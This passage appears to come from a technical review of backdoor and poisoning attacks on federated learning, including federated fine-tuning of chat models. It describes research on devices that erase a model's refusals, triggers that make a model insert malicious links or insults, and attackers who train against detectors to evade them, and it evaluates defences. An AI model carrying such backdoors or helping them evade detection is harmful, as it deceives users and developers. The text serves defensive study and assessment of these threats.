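By 2025 there were so many attacks and defences, tested under such different conditions, that it was hard to tell which ones worked. Some of the code also had errors. One attack had even used the same data for training and testing. Dao, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *BackFed*, built a common benchmark with 14 attacks and 17 defences. They made 10 percent of devices malicious, three times the higher share that Sun and colleagues had used. The table gives attack success rates with plain averaging and with clipping:

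| Attack | Photos, no defence | Photos, clipping | Handwriting, no defence | Handwriting, clipping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One round, oversized updates | 99.4% | 0.0% | 87.6% | 0.5% |
| Many rounds, inputs with an added mark | 58.2% | 48.9% | 65.2% | 66.9% |
| Many rounds, rare inputs | 46.6% | 46.8% | 91.6% | 93.8% |

Clipping almost eliminated the one-round attacks but did little against the repeated ones. It limits only an update's length, and the repeated attacks did not need unusually long updates. Clipping did help the model recover in one case. After the attack with an added mark ended, its success rate on photos stayed above 50 percent for 127 rounds with clipping and 263 without. Clipping made no such difference on handwriting.

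On photos, the strongest attack in the benchmark succeeded every time against seven of the eight ways of combining updates. The attack uses specially optimised inputs, which could already fool the model up to 60 percent of the time before any poisoning, so this figure exaggerates the effect of poisoned training. The eighth method reduced the success rate to 60.8 percent, so it may have removed most of what the poisoning had added.

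### How many devices an attacker could control

In an app with a billion users, 10 percent would be 100 million phones. Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues had already objected to assumptions like this in *Back to the Drawing Board* (2021). Leading attack papers at the time assumed that up to 25 percent of devices were malicious. Google's phone keyboard has about a billion installations, so 25 percent would be 250 million phones.

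Buying that many phones at $25 each, the price they suggest, would cost more than $6 billion. An attacker could instead break into other people's phones, but would have to evade security software and keep the malicious code working as the app changed. Anyone with that much access could make money more directly by stealing passwords or committing bank fraud. An insider at the app's developer might reach enough phones, but could probably control the server too, and most of these defences assume an honest server.

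Shejwalkar and colleagues suggest that realistic attackers could control the updates of at most 0.01 percent of devices, or alter the training data on at most 0.1 percent. In a system of a billion phones, 0.01 percent is still 100,000. The researchers based these limits on earlier surveys and discussions with experts, so the limits are informed judgements rather than measurements. Two of the four authors worked at Google, which gave them a close view of a real system but also an interest in the answer.

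The limits also assume that the service can keep out fake devices. A compromised device belongs to a real user and holds that user's data, while a fake one has no real user's data. *Fake or Compromised?* (Mozaffari, Choudhary and Houmansadr, 2024) points out that papers about compromised devices usually assumed that they made up less than 1 percent of the total, while papers about fake devices assumed more than 10 percent. Large companies such as Google and Apple have protections against fake devices, but apps built on third-party software may not.

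Compromised devices can cost an attacker 100 times as much as fake ones. Mozaffari and colleagues assume that an attacker can buy control of a hacked device for $1, and that 1 percent of hacked devices have the target app. Getting 100 compromised devices with the app then means buying 10,000 hacked devices for $10,000. A hundred fake devices cost only $100, because any hacked device will do.

Fake devices did less damage than compromised ones because the attacker had no real data to work from. In a simulation that used photos and clipping, with 10 percent of devices malicious, accuracy fell to 52.5 percent with fake devices and 41.7 percent with compromised ones. Combining 3 compromised devices with 108 fake ones lowered accuracy to 46.2 percent for about $300.

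These prices are low partly because the simulated service had only 1,000 devices. An attacker who wanted to make up 10 percent of a service with 100 million real users would need about 11 million fake devices, which would cost about $11 million at the same price per device. Cheap attacks of this kind are mainly a danger to small services that do not check who joins. The experiments measured only general damage to accuracy, so they do not show that fake devices could plant a backdoor as cheaply.

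Later papers often still allow for many malicious devices. *CARVY-FL* (2026) distinguishes between fake and compromised devices and treats backdoors as the main threat. But *Hammer and Anvil* (2025) calls it a common assumption that attackers control up to just under half of devices, and *FAROS* (2026) assumes only that most devices in each round are honest. This caution is reasonable for a defence, because one that can handle a larger attack should also handle a smaller one. But an attack that succeeds with 10 percent of devices may fail with 0.01 percent.

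| Malicious share | Phones out of a billion | Where the share appears |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 100,000 | Limit for controlling updates in Shejwalkar and colleagues; word prediction in *How To Backdoor Federated Learning* |
| 0.1% | 1 million | Limit for altering data in Shejwalkar and colleagues |
| 0.33% | 3.3 million | Lower share in Sun and colleagues |
| 0.5–1% | 5–10 million | Backdoors on rare inputs in Wang and colleagues |
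| 3.3% | 33 million | Higher share in Sun and colleagues |
| 10% | 100 million | Benchmark by Dao and colleagues |
| Just under 50% | Just under 500 million | Assumption in *Hammer and Anvil* |

Hospitals and banks differ because there are so few of them. If ten hospitals train a model together, one bad participant makes up 10 percent of the group. Shejwalkar and colleagues consider an attack through such an institution's updates unlikely because contracts bind the participants and professionals maintain their software. In their simulations with 50 institutions, altering users' data had no effect on the model's general accuracy. This offers some reassurance about outsiders, but less about a dishonest insider or a hospital whose data contain a systematic fault.

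### Whether so few would be enough

Shejwalkar and colleagues also tested how much damage attackers could do within their limits. Their introduction gives these accuracies for plain averaging, without any defence:

| Task | No attack | Altered data on 0.1% of devices | Control of updates from 0.01% of devices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwriting | 83.4% | 81.4% | 73.4% |
| Photos | 86.6% | 85.1% | 82.9% |
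| Shopping records | 85.4% | 85.3% | 76.4% |

The handwriting figures are uncertain, because the paper's results section gives losses of about 5 points for altered data and 2 points for controlled updates. No attack within the limits caused a loss of more than about 1 point against clipping or either of two rules that discard outliers. Even with 1 percent of devices malicious, the loss was below 1 point in most settings. In a longer test of 5,000 rounds with 0.1 percent of devices malicious, clipping kept the loss below 5 points.

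Plain averaging did fairly well partly because the server rarely chose a malicious device. With 50 devices in each round and 0.01 percent of them malicious, one would appear about once in 200 rounds, or two or three times in the whole handwriting experiment. A production system may use up to 5,000 devices per round, so at the same share it would choose a malicious device about once every two rounds. Without clipping, a single appearance can wreck the model, so the result for plain averaging may not hold at that scale. The result for clipping is more likely to hold, because with clipping the influence of malicious devices depends on their share rather than on how many devices take part.

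All these figures are for attacks meant to make the model worse in general, so they don't show whether the same few devices could plant a backdoor. To cause general damage, an attacker must change the model's answers on a large part of its inputs, while nearly all the honest updates counteract the change. A backdoor changes only a few answers, and honest updates may do little to correct them. Shejwalkar and colleagues acknowledge that a simple way of altering training data can plant a backdoor despite leading defences, although similar attempts to cause general damage fail even without a defence.

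There is some evidence about backdoors when so few devices are malicious. In the 2018 word-prediction experiment, 8 malicious devices among 80,000 (0.01 percent) planted a backdoor that worked half the time. But the server in that experiment did not clip updates, and the experiments that tested backdoors against clipping used much larger shares of malicious devices.

The earlier arithmetic suggests, roughly, that with a clipping bound of 3 and 0.01 percent of devices malicious, the attacker can move the model by at most 0.0003 per round on average. In Sun and colleagues' experiment, even 0.1 per round, over 300 times more, was too little for the backdoor to work. So a backdoor on common inputs would probably fail at this share of malicious devices if the system enforced clipping. Backdoors on rare inputs are harder to judge. Honest updates may not undo the attacker's small steps, but the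 lowest share that Wang and colleagues report as sufficient is still 50 times higher.

More recent evidence confirms that backdoors succeed more often when more devices are malicious. In *SoK*, Lian, Zeng and Wang (2026) ran 875 simulations in matched sets, using image classifiers. In 30 settings, they compared one malicious device among 100 with several, keeping the backdoor and the honest devices the same. Adding attackers raised the average success rate in every setting, by 7.5 to 83.4 percentage points. A service that keeps out most malicious devices is therefore safer, even if some get in.

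This makes checks on who may join more valuable, but it does not replace clipping. In a service with 10 million users and 1,000 devices per round, if 0.01 percent of users were malicious, a malicious device would still take part about once every ten rounds. If that device could send an update of any size, the small share of malicious users would offer no protection. Under secure aggregation, each device would therefore have to prove that it had clipped its update.

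### Defences that need to read each update

Many other defences need more than an update's length. Lian and colleagues list what different defences have to observe, and most of those that filter updates need to see each one separately:

| Defence | What the server needs |
|---|---|
| Clipping | The length of each update, or proof that it is within the bound |
| Adding noise to the average | Only the sum |
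| Taking the median, or dropping extreme values, for each weight | Every number in every update |
| Keeping updates that are close to one another | The distance between every pair of updates |
| Looking for devices that behave inconsistently | Each device's updates over many rounds |
| Comparing updates with a trusted example | Every update, plus some clean data |
| Testing or repairing the finished model | The combined model, and sometimes clean data |

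General-purpose cryptography could in principle carry out the more complicated comparisons on hidden updates, but Lycklama and colleagues judge that this would take far too much computation. The comparisons can be demanding even when the updates are visible. A round with 5,000 devices has about 12.5 million pairs of updates to compare, and each update has as many values as the model has parameters.

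The benchmark by Dao and colleagues suggests that secure aggregation removes less protection against backdoors than a reviewer might think, because many of these defences performed poorly even when the server could read everything. On photos, the best detector caught 83 percent of the malicious updates in the attack with an added mark, and 83 percent of the updates it flagged were malicious, but the researchers had told it how many to look for. On handwriting, both figures fell to 26 percent. Another detector caught 94 percent of the malicious updates on handwriting but only 10 percent on photos.

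Two detectors also raised many false alarms. In handwriting rounds with no malicious devices, one flagged 99 percent of the updates and the other flagged 39 percent. Some methods for combining updates made the model less accurate even when nobody was attacking it. Plain averaging reached 74.8 percent accuracy on handwriting and clipping reached 73.3 percent, but taking the median of each weight reached only 54.1 percent. The method that had done best against the strongest attack on photos reached 27.9 percent.

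Filtering can also exclude people whose data are merely unusual. Wang and colleagues gave ten honest devices the same kind of rare photos that the attacker held, but with correct labels. A filter that kept only the update closest to the others never chose one from these ten devices, so the model could not learn from the examples that would have corrected the backdoor.

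## Experiments on language models

A poisoned image classifier gives wrong labels, but a poisoned chat model may stop refusing requests it should decline. It may also acquire a backdoor and, for example, add a malicious link to its answer whenever a certain phrase appears in the question. A reviewer can find lost refusals by trying a list of harmful requests on the combined model, but cannot find a backdoor this way.

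Either kind of harm can come from an update that looks normal. Devices usually fine-tune chat models by instruction tuning, or training on pairs of requests and answers. Most honest examples teach the model to answer fully and directly. Unsafe examples teach it to do the same for requests it should refuse, so the two can change the weights in similar ways.

### Losing refusals

Ye, Chai and colleagues (2024), in *Emerging Safety Attack and Defense in Federated Instruction Tuning*, showed how much damage malicious devices can do. They simulated ten devices, three of them malicious, that trained an adapter for the 7-billion-weight version of Llama 2. Each device held 500 examples, and three of the ten took part in each of 100 rounds. The malicious devices trained normally, but on data in which harmful requests received compliant answers.

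The researchers then put a standard list of harmful requests to the combined model, and a second language model judged whether each answer was safe. They used two collections of honest conversations and two sets of unsafe data. The table gives the percentage of safe answers:

| Honest data | Unsafe data | No attack | Attack | Attack, best of six older defences | Attack, then repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
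| LMSYS-Chat | First set | 66.2% | 26.0% | 27.9% | 84.2% |
| LMSYS-Chat | Second set | 66.2% | 11.4% | 16.7% | 83.1% |
| WildChat | First set | 43.3% | 12.3% | 14.0% | 82.1% |
| WildChat | Second set | 43.3% | 5.8% | 10.2% | 72.5% |

On LMSYS-Chat, the model's score for ordinary helpfulness hardly moved, so a test of everyday conversation would have missed the attack.

The six older defences all rely on comparing updates. According to the abstract, they improved safety by at most 4 percentage points, but the paper's tables show gains of up to 5.4 points on the same measure and one gain of 15 points on a cruder measure based on refusal phrases. That gain raised the cruder score to only 46 percent, compared with 79 percent without an attack.

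To see why the defences did so badly, Ye and colleagues measured how closely the devices' updates pointed in the same direction. In this test, four of the ten devices were malicious, and the honest ones held three different kinds of data. The malicious updates did not form a separate group. Krum, a rule that keeps the updates closest to the others, gave zero weight to two honest devices.

To repair the model, the server trains the combined adapter for another 500 steps after the last round, leaving the individual updates untouched. It uses 1,000 examples, a mix of harmful requests with refusals and ordinary requests with helpful answers. The results depended heavily on the source of the examples. The table shows the results with examples written by a separate language model. For the setting in the first row, examples from an existing dataset raised the share of safe answers to only 44 percent,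 while examples written by the attacked model itself raised it to 73 percent but reduced helpfulness somewhat.

In every row the repaired model was safer than the unattacked model, so the repair did more than undo the attack. The researchers had started from a version of Llama 2 without chat training, which had to learn most of its refusals during the experiment, and the extra examples taught refusal better than the honest devices' data did. A developer would have good reason to add such training even without suspecting an attack. The training needs only the combined model, so it works with secure aggregation. But these tests used openly harmful requests, so they don't show that the same training would remove a backdoor.

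### Poisoned data on honest devices

An attacker may not need to control any devices, because people and companies often train on data from public collections or from their users, and the attacker may be able to plant examples there. Zhao, Hu and Liu (2026), in *Revisiting Backdoor Threat in Federated Instruction Tuning from a Signal Aggregation Perspective*, simulated this with ten devices that all followed the rules, some of which held poisoned data. They trained adapters for two 7-billion-weight models, Vicuna and Llama 2, to answer factual questions.

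| Affected devices | Poisoned share of each affected device's data | Poisoned share of all data | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| All ten | 10% | 10% | 93% to more than 99% |
| All ten | 2% | 2% | Over 70% |
| Four | 10% | 4% | Over 60% |
| One | 10% | 1% | Under 1% |

Accuracy on ordinary questions fell only slightly as the poisoned share rose.

Zhao and colleagues explain these results by comparing the backdoor to a signal in noise. Affected devices all learn the same link between trigger and answer, so part of each of their updates points in the same direction. Averaging shrinks this shared part less than it shrinks random differences. If four of ten devices each contribute a shift of 1 in the same direction, the average moves by 0.4. Independent random differences of about 1 in all ten updates partly cancel, leaving only about 0.3 in the average.

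They measure the strength of the shared push with a ratio. Let u be the combined update and u_b the part of it that lies along the backdoor's direction. Then

backdoor signal-to-noise ratio = ‖u_b‖² / ‖u − u_b‖²

During training, this ratio rose quickly, peaked and then slowly declined. Once the model has learned the backdoor, poisoned examples change it little, and the affected devices' updates start to resemble the others. The ratio helps explain the attack but would be of little use to a reviewer. The researchers estimated the backdoor's direction by subtracting the clean devices' average update from the affected devices' average update, which required knowing which devices were affected.

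The results are more encouraging than the abstract, which describes existing defences as "fundamentally ineffective" against this threat. Krum and FreqFed, which transforms updates into frequencies and keeps the largest group of similar ones, held attack success close to zero as long as fewer than half the devices were affected. They reduced ordinary accuracy by about 1 to 2 percent. A third defence, FoundationFL, did not stop attack success from rising with the number of affected devices. Once most devices held poisoned data, all three performed badly, as one would expect of methods that favour the majority of updates.

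The abstract's claim therefore holds when poison has reached most devices, but not when it has reached only a few. This distinction matters less when updates are hidden, because Krum and FreqFed both need access to every update. Clipping would probably help as little here as it did against the repeated attacks on image classifiers.

### Detectors that read each adapter

Two defences from 2026 look for malicious devices in their adapters, one with the help of labelled examples and the other without.

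Tao, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Safe-FedLLM*, trained a detector before the federated training began, on adapter updates that they had labelled as honest or malicious. The detector is a simple one. It takes the changes in the B matrices of the model's first layer, scales them to a standard length and lists them as a vector x. It then calculates

s = σ(a · x + c)

where a and c are numbers fixed during the detector's training, and σ converts any number into a probability between 0 and 1. A high s means that the update is probably malicious. The server uses these scores to reduce a suspect device's weight in the average, and it skips a round altogether if nearly every participant looks suspect.

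The main tests used the 8-billion-weight version of Llama 3.1 and ten devices, three of them malicious. On one pair of datasets, 14.8 percent of answers were safe with plain averaging and 20.6 percent with the best of seven older defences. The strongest version of the new method reached 77.1 percent, slightly above the 75.8 percent reached with no malicious devices. When half the devices were malicious, it still reached 75.4 percent.

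This seems to contradict the finding of Ye and colleagues that malicious updates look like honest ones, especially as both papers used the same collections of honest and unsafe data. The likely explanation is that comparing whole updates with one another can miss a small, consistent difference that a detector can learn to detect from labelled examples. The older defences, which had no such examples, failed in both papers.

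The method's labelled examples are also its weakness, because they came from the same collections as the test attacks. Although the individual examples were different, the results are weak evidence of how well the method detects unfamiliar kinds of unsafe data. Tao and colleagues acknowledge that each base model needs its own detector and that the devices' adapters must start from the same random numbers as the adapters used to train the detector. The detector also becomes less reliable as the shared model changes. The strongest version avoids this by having each device train a second adapter used only for checking, which raised the memory needed from about 21 to 41 gigabytes. This version also assumes that a malicious device trains the second adapter as instructed.

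Chen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *FedGraph*, look for unusually similar updates, without using labelled examples. Malicious devices share a goal, so their updates should resemble one another more than honest updates do. The server builds a graph that links any two devices whose updates point in nearly the same direction, describes each device by its position in the graph, and excludes devices whose positions are unusual.

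In the main experiments, up to four of ten devices were malicious and all ten took part in every round. Against a backdoor meant to make a Llama 2 chat model insult the user, FedGraph caught 95.5 percent of malicious updates and wrongly flagged 2.3 percent of honest ones. It reduced the attack's success rate to zero, from between 44 and 92 percent. FreqFed caught 23 percent of malicious updates and wrongly flagged 52 percent of honest ones. FLAME, which combines filtering with clipping and noise, did no better.

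With FedGraph, backdoors that make the model misjudge whether a sentence is positive or negative still had success rates between 29 and 50 percent across three models, although the abstract says that FedGraph consistently keeps attack success below 10 percent. The rate was often about as high without the trigger, so most of this apparent success was probably ordinary error.

FedGraph was much worse at detecting a single malicious device. It caught the device only 30 to 40 percent of the time and wrongly flagged about 12 percent of honest updates, which excluded about one of the nine honest devices per round. The missed detections did little harm, because one malicious device in ten achieved an average success rate of only about 10 percent even with plain averaging. But with three malicious devices, there was one backdoor of the five that FedGraph stopped no better than plain averaging did,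 catching just 17 percent of the updates that carried it.

The models in the paper's text-quality comparison also predict ordinary text badly. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, and blind guessing gives a perplexity equal to the number of tokens in the model's vocabulary. Plain averaging produced a perplexity of about 256,000, which is worse than blind guessing for any of the three models. FedGraph reduced it to 353, which is still poor. A reviewer could likely tell that something had gone wrong with these models without a special detector.

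An adapter's behaviour can also reveal that it is malicious. In *Backdoor Mitigation in Decentralized LLM Fine-Tuning*, Biswas, Garcia Bourrée and colleagues (2026) studied 16 organisations that exchange adapters directly, without a central server. A single attacker made its neighbours' models refuse 48 to 63 percent of questions that contained the trigger. In the proposed defence, the neighbours run each adapter they receive on test prompts, pool their findings and vote on whether to accept it. This cut attack success to at most 2.2 percent and rejected at most 4.7 percent of honest adapters. The neighbours could run these tests only because they held the complete adapter.

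### Filters that run on the device

If nobody else may see an update, the device can check its own data before training. In *FedDetox*, Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2026) designed a filter for people who mean no harm but whose messages and saved texts contain unsafe material. A safety classifier with 8 billion weights is too large for most phones, so they trained a model with 25 million weights to imitate such a classifier.

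The devices use preference training, in which each example contains a better and a worse answer to the same request. When the filter flags a request as unsafe, the device labels a standard refusal as the better answer and the original harmful reply as the worse one, so the model learns to refuse such requests.

The simulation had ten devices, two of which took part in each round, and a chat model with 1.5 billion weights that had already learned to refuse. About 40 percent of the training prompts were harmful. The table shows what happened to the model, with attack success measured on openly harmful requests:

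| Model | Attack success rate | Score for truthfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Before federated training | 10.8% | 46.9% |
| After training on unfiltered data | 30.8% | 33.9% |
| After training with the filter | 14.0% | 38.9% |

Here, unlike in the Llama 2 experiment, federated training clearly eroded the model's existing refusals. The filter restored most of them. Deleting the flagged examples without adding refusals was much less effective, leaving attack success at 25.6 percent, so much of the filter's benefit came from the added refusals. The filter did not fully protect truthfulness, which was 45.8 percent after training on clean data alone. A method that repeatedly rewords harmful requests still succeeded 61 percent of the time, mainly because of the small model's own weakness, since the figure had been 67 percent before any federated training.

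The paper describes the filter's computing overhead as negligible, but the experiments ran on data-centre processors, and the filter might be harder to run within a phone's battery and memory limits.

In *ProtegoFed*, Zhao, Hu and colleagues (2026) return to honest organisations whose data contains planted backdoor examples, and try to find the individual poisoned examples. Each device computes how each of its examples would change one small matrix in the adapter. Poisoned examples all train the model to give the same response, so they tend to change the matrix in similar ways, and the device can use this to sort its data into groups. It cannot safely assume that the largest group is clean, because some devices may hold mostly poisoned data.

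Each device therefore sends the server the average for its largest group. The server finds the main cluster among these averages and sends back the cluster's centre. Each device then keeps the examples that fall in the same group as this centre. The procedure runs once, before training, and adds about 1 percent to the total time.

With 25 devices, each with 10 percent of its data poisoned, the method found between 92 and 100 percent of the poisoned examples, and attack success fell to zero in all 16 combinations of dataset and backdoor. As expected in this setting, defences that follow the majority of devices failed. On one of the four datasets, three of the four backdoors still worked more than 90 percent of the time against both Krum and FreqFed.

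Consulting the server made a large difference. In one test, 60 percent of the devices held mostly poisoned data, from two attackers. Devices found 11 percent of the poisoned examples on their own and 99 percent with the server's help. The filter sometimes discarded clean examples too, but when there was no poison, it lowered accuracy by less than 1 percentage point. The filter also worked on models from 1 billion to 70 billion weights, a much wider range than in the other experiments.

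Both filters depend on devices running them honestly. When *ProtegoFed* added malicious devices that skipped the filtering, the honest devices could still clean their own data. But with 40 percent of the devices malicious, the backdoor worked about 40 percent of the time. Bringing that back to zero also required FreqFed, which needs the server to read the updates.

### What still works under secure aggregation

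Secure aggregation rules out detectors that read each adapter. Filtering on the device avoids this problem only if the device sends nothing else that the server must see individually.

| Where the defence works | Defence | What others must receive from each device | Works with secure aggregation as it stands? |
|---|---|---|---|
| On each adapter | Krum and FreqFed, as tested by Zhao and colleagues | Its update | No |
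| On each adapter | Detector of Tao and colleagues | Its update and, in the strongest version, a second adapter | No |
| On each adapter | Graph in *FedGraph* | Its update | No |
| On each adapter | Tests and vote of Biswas and colleagues | Its complete adapter | No |
| On the device | Filter in *FedDetox* | Only its share of the sum | Yes |
| On the device | Filter in *ProtegoFed* | Its share of the sum, plus one average before training | Only in part |
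| On the combined model | Safety training of Ye and colleagues | Only its share of the sum | Yes |

The extra message in *ProtegoFed* is an exception. The average a device sends does not correspond to any real example, as the paper points out, but it is an average of gradients converted to frequencies, and the server can reverse the conversion. The server would then learn how a large part of the device's data would change one matrix of 16,384 numbers. That reveals less than a full update, and recovering text from it may be difficult, but secure aggregation is meant to withhold this sort of information about individual devices. The server can't use a simple sum instead, because it has to separate the averages of clean devices from those of poisoned ones. Later rounds need only the sum of the updates.

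The successful defences help the reviewer less than their number suggests. The filter in *FedDetox* deals with accidental harm on devices that cooperate, and further safety training deals with lost refusals, whatever caused them. The defences that performed well against backdoors planted by malicious devices all read individual adapters, which would take a lot of computation under encryption. A scanner for the finished model would have to find the backdoor without knowing where it came from.

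### From ten devices to millions

Ten simulated devices are a fair model of ten hospitals. *FedGraph* predicts that federations that train language models will have a few dozen to a few hundred institutions. The experiments may be a reasonable guide to federations of that kind, but less so to federations of phones.

In a ten-device experiment, even one malicious device makes up 10 percent of the total, which is 1,000 times the share that Shejwalkar and colleagues considered realistic for an attacker controlling phones' updates (0.01 percent). The share seems to matter more than the number of devices. When Ye and colleagues repeated their attack with 50 and 100 devices, 30 percent of them malicious, safe answers fell from about 55 percent to about 10 percent in both cases, much as they had with ten devices. The success rates measured with 30 or 40 percent of devices malicious therefore probably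 exaggerate what an attacker could do to a large phone service.

Poisoned data could reach a larger share, because an attacker who plants examples in a popular collection doesn't have to pay for or break into any device. The danger is greater for companies that train on collected data than for a keyboard that learns from its owner's typing, though phones also store text that other people wrote.

Devices also take part far more often in these simulations than they would in a large service. With three of ten chosen in each round, a device contributes about 30 times in 100 rounds. If a service chose 10,000 phones out of 10 million, each phone would contribute about once in 1,000 rounds. A malicious phone would have few chances to reinforce a backdoor, but a detector that builds up a record of each device would have little data on any of them.

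False alarms also become a bigger problem. A detector that wrongly flags 2.3 percent of honest updates does little harm among ten devices, but in a round of 5,000 phones it would flag about 116 honest ones. If 0.01 percent of phones were malicious, one would appear only every second round on average, so almost all the phones the detector excluded would be honest.

In one respect, small experiments make a defence look worse than it would be at scale. When Chen and colleagues added enough noise for differential privacy with ε = 3, all five backdoors failed completely, but the model wrote gibberish. With only ten devices, the noise was large compared with the average update. If there were 5,000 devices, with the same clipping bound and the same noise added to the sum, the noise in the average would be 500 times smaller. McMahan and colleagues averaged about 5,000 updates per round in 2017, and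 their next-word model lost almost no accuracy, although it was much smaller than a modern chat model.

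## Testing the combined model

Even under secure aggregation, the developer can test the combined model and compare it with earlier versions. A fixed set of questions shows whether accuracy has fallen, and a list of harmful requests shows whether the model has stopped refusing any of them. If users complain that a certain phrase produces strange answers, the developer can try the phrase.

These tests work only if somebody knows what to look for. According to Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026), testing for known behaviour is relatively straightforward, but guarding against manipulation that nobody has identified yet is harder. If a backdoor's trigger is a phrase of four tokens (words or pieces of words) from a vocabulary of 49,152, there are about 5.8 × 10¹⁸ possible phrases, and a developer testing a million every second would need about 185,000 years to try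 them all.

Testing on ordinary prompts is a poor substitute for this search. If 10,000 ordinary prompts produce no bad answers, the developer can be 95 percent confident that fewer than about 3 in 10,000 such prompts would produce one, but learns nothing about prompts that contain the trigger.

In practice the search can be much easier, because backdoors are imprecise. Microsoft found that part of a trigger often activates the backdoor, and that a single token is enough in some models. But a trigger can also be a topic or a writing style. And the developer has to recognise the bad behaviour when it appears, which is difficult when it is as subtle as a slightly wrong medical answer.

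### Detectors trained on known backdoors

Some detectors examine a model's weights instead of its answers. *PEFTGuard* (Sun, Cong and colleagues, 2024) trained a neural network to sort adapters into clean and backdoored ones. For each layer, the detector's input is the products BA that the adapter adds to two of the model's weight matrices. For the 7-billion-weight Llama 2, the input is 64 matrices of 4,096 rows and columns, or just over a billion numbers. The detector doesn't need test prompts or any knowledge of the trigger or the training data.

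The detector needs labelled examples. The researchers produced 13,300 adapters, usually 250 clean and 250 backdoored for each combination of model, task and backdoor, and kept a fifth for testing. Accuracy in the main tests was between 98 and 100 percent. The researchers give no separate false-alarm rate, but if half the test adapters were clean, an accuracy of 98.3 percent means the detector wrongly flagged at most 3.3 percent of the clean ones.

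Unfamiliar backdoors were much harder to detect. When a detector trained on one type of trigger was tested on another, its accuracy was usually between 50 and 64 percent, compared with 50 percent for guessing. Training on three types and averaging several detectors raised accuracy on a fourth type to between 90 and 95 percent.

Sun and colleagues also tested an attacker who had trained a copy of the detector and could adjust adapters to pass it. In one test every adjusted adapter passed, but the backdoor's success rate fell from almost 100 percent to 46 percent. They conclude that an attacker must give up much of the backdoor's effectiveness to evade detection. However, the model's accuracy on ordinary inputs stayed at 97 percent in that test, and a backdoor that works almost half the time is still a serious fault.

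They never tried the detector on an average of many adapters, which is what a federated developer has. Averaging changes the structure that the detector examines. If a server averages the B and A matrices of two devices separately, the combined adapter is

((B₁ + B₂) / 2) · ((A₁ + A₂) / 2) = (B₁A₁ + B₁A₂ + B₂A₁ + B₂A₂) / 4

The products B₁A₂ and B₂A₁ each combine matrices from two devices, and neither device trained these combinations. A detector trained only on single adapters may not work on them. The developer could train a detector on combined adapters instead, but each training example would require simulating a full federated run. The *PEFTGuard* detector reached 97 percent accuracy with 100 training examples, so this might be feasible for a small model.

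Simpler detectors need less computation. Puertolas Merenciano, Vasyagina and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Backdoored LoRAs from Weights Alone*, reduced each adapter to 20 numbers that describe how large its changes are and how concentrated they are in a few directions. For each of three models with 2 to 3 billion weights, they trained a detector on 400 clean and 100 backdoored adapters. Each detector then classified 50 new adapters of each kind without a mistake. With only 50 clean adapters in the test, the actual false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 6 percent. The test backdoors also used the same two triggers as the training examples.

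*Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (Lelle, 2026) shows how fragile such results can be. One statistic, the spread in size among an adapter's matrices, perfectly separated clean from backdoored adapters on a model with 1.5 billion weights. On a 7-billion-weight model, it would pick out the backdoored adapter from a pair, one clean and one backdoored, only 65 percent of the time. At that size, the random numbers used to start training affected the statistic more than the backdoor did. The cut-off for rank 16 also failed at other ranks, missing every backdoored adapter at rank 8 and flagging every clean one at rank 32.

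Running the model worked better. Lelle put various phrases in front of test prompts and looked for changes in the answers. This caught 83 to 87 percent of backdoored adapters with no false alarms, even when none of the phrases resembled the trigger. The same cut-off also worked on the larger model. However, changed answers were easy to notice because these adapters only sorted prompts into harmless ones and attacks, whereas a chat model's answers vary far more.

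IARPA, the US intelligence community's research agency, reached a similar view of weight analysis after several years of detector competitions. In *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence*, the final report of IARPA's TrojAI programme, Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026) conclude that weight analysis works best on small models and much less well on large ones. Searching for the trigger was arguably the most successful approach, but it takes a lot of computation. They regard large language models as an unsolved problem.

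### Searching for the trigger

Microsoft built a scanner that narrows this search. Backdoored models tend to memorise their poisoned examples especially well, so the scanner prompts the model with markers from its chat format until it produces fragments of its training data. The scanner then extracts phrases from these fragments and tests how the model responds to them. It treats a phrase as suspicious if the model concentrates on it almost regardless of the rest of the prompt, or if the phrase makes the answer unusually predictable.

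Microsoft tested the scanner on models with 270 million to 14 billion weights. Khilar (2026) reports in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* that it detected 36 of 41 backdoored models, with no false alarms. The scanner works best when the trigger always produces the same answer. Backdoors that lead to varied output, such as insecure code, are harder to reconstruct.

Triggers without a fixed wording may also leave less to find. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) examined a backdoor triggered by an obsession with a fictional franchise. When the researchers let the model write freely 512 times, only one text was related to the backdoor. Microsoft's prompts might have produced more related texts.

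In a federated system, this kind of search conflicts with protecting users' privacy, because the text it extracts from the model could include an honest user's private messages. Differential privacy would reduce that risk by limiting what the model can memorise from any one device, but it would also leave less for the scanner to find if a single device held all the poisoned examples.

A developer can avoid drawing out text by comparing the combined model's weights with those from which training started. Khilar measures how strongly the changes in the early layers act on each token in the vocabulary. The raw scores are of little use, because two unrelated clean models, fine-tuned from the same original, gave rankings with a correlation of 0.78. Khilar therefore trains a handful of clean models and calculates

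z = (token's score − its average score in the clean models) / (its standard deviation in the clean models)

For a backdoor with the trigger "Quartz ledger:", the token with the highest z out of 49,152 was "ledger". On two models with fewer than half a billion weights, the top token was part of the trigger for all 14 ordinary backdoors. But an attacker who knew the statistic and trained against it evaded detection every time, and the backdoor still worked on every test prompt.

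*Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin, 2026) compared several methods of this kind on a model with 4 billion weights. Each method turns the differences between two models into ranked lists of words. If a backdoor makes the model talk about whales, "whale" should come near the top. The best method put a word that named the backdoor among its first ten in 11 of 12 settings.

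The researchers knew which word to look for, but a reviewer would have to recognise it without knowing it in advance. They also trained clean models on the same prompts, including those with the trigger, and found that two apparent detections came from ordinary training. Every method missed some backdoors, including ones designed to escape it.

All of these searches can still be run under secure aggregation, since they need neither the updates nor the training data. But they were designed for a model fine-tuned by one party. A combined model also reflects training on thousands of honest devices, so a list of changed words might mostly show what users write about.

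### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

Some backdoors are beyond any detector that runs in a reasonable time. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, proved this for classifiers, using assumptions from cryptography. Let M be an honestly trained model, M′ a backdoored one, and T a test that outputs 1 if a model looks suspicious. The backdoor is undetectable if, for every efficient test T,

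|Pr[T(M) = 1] − Pr[T(M′) = 1]| ≤ negl(λ)

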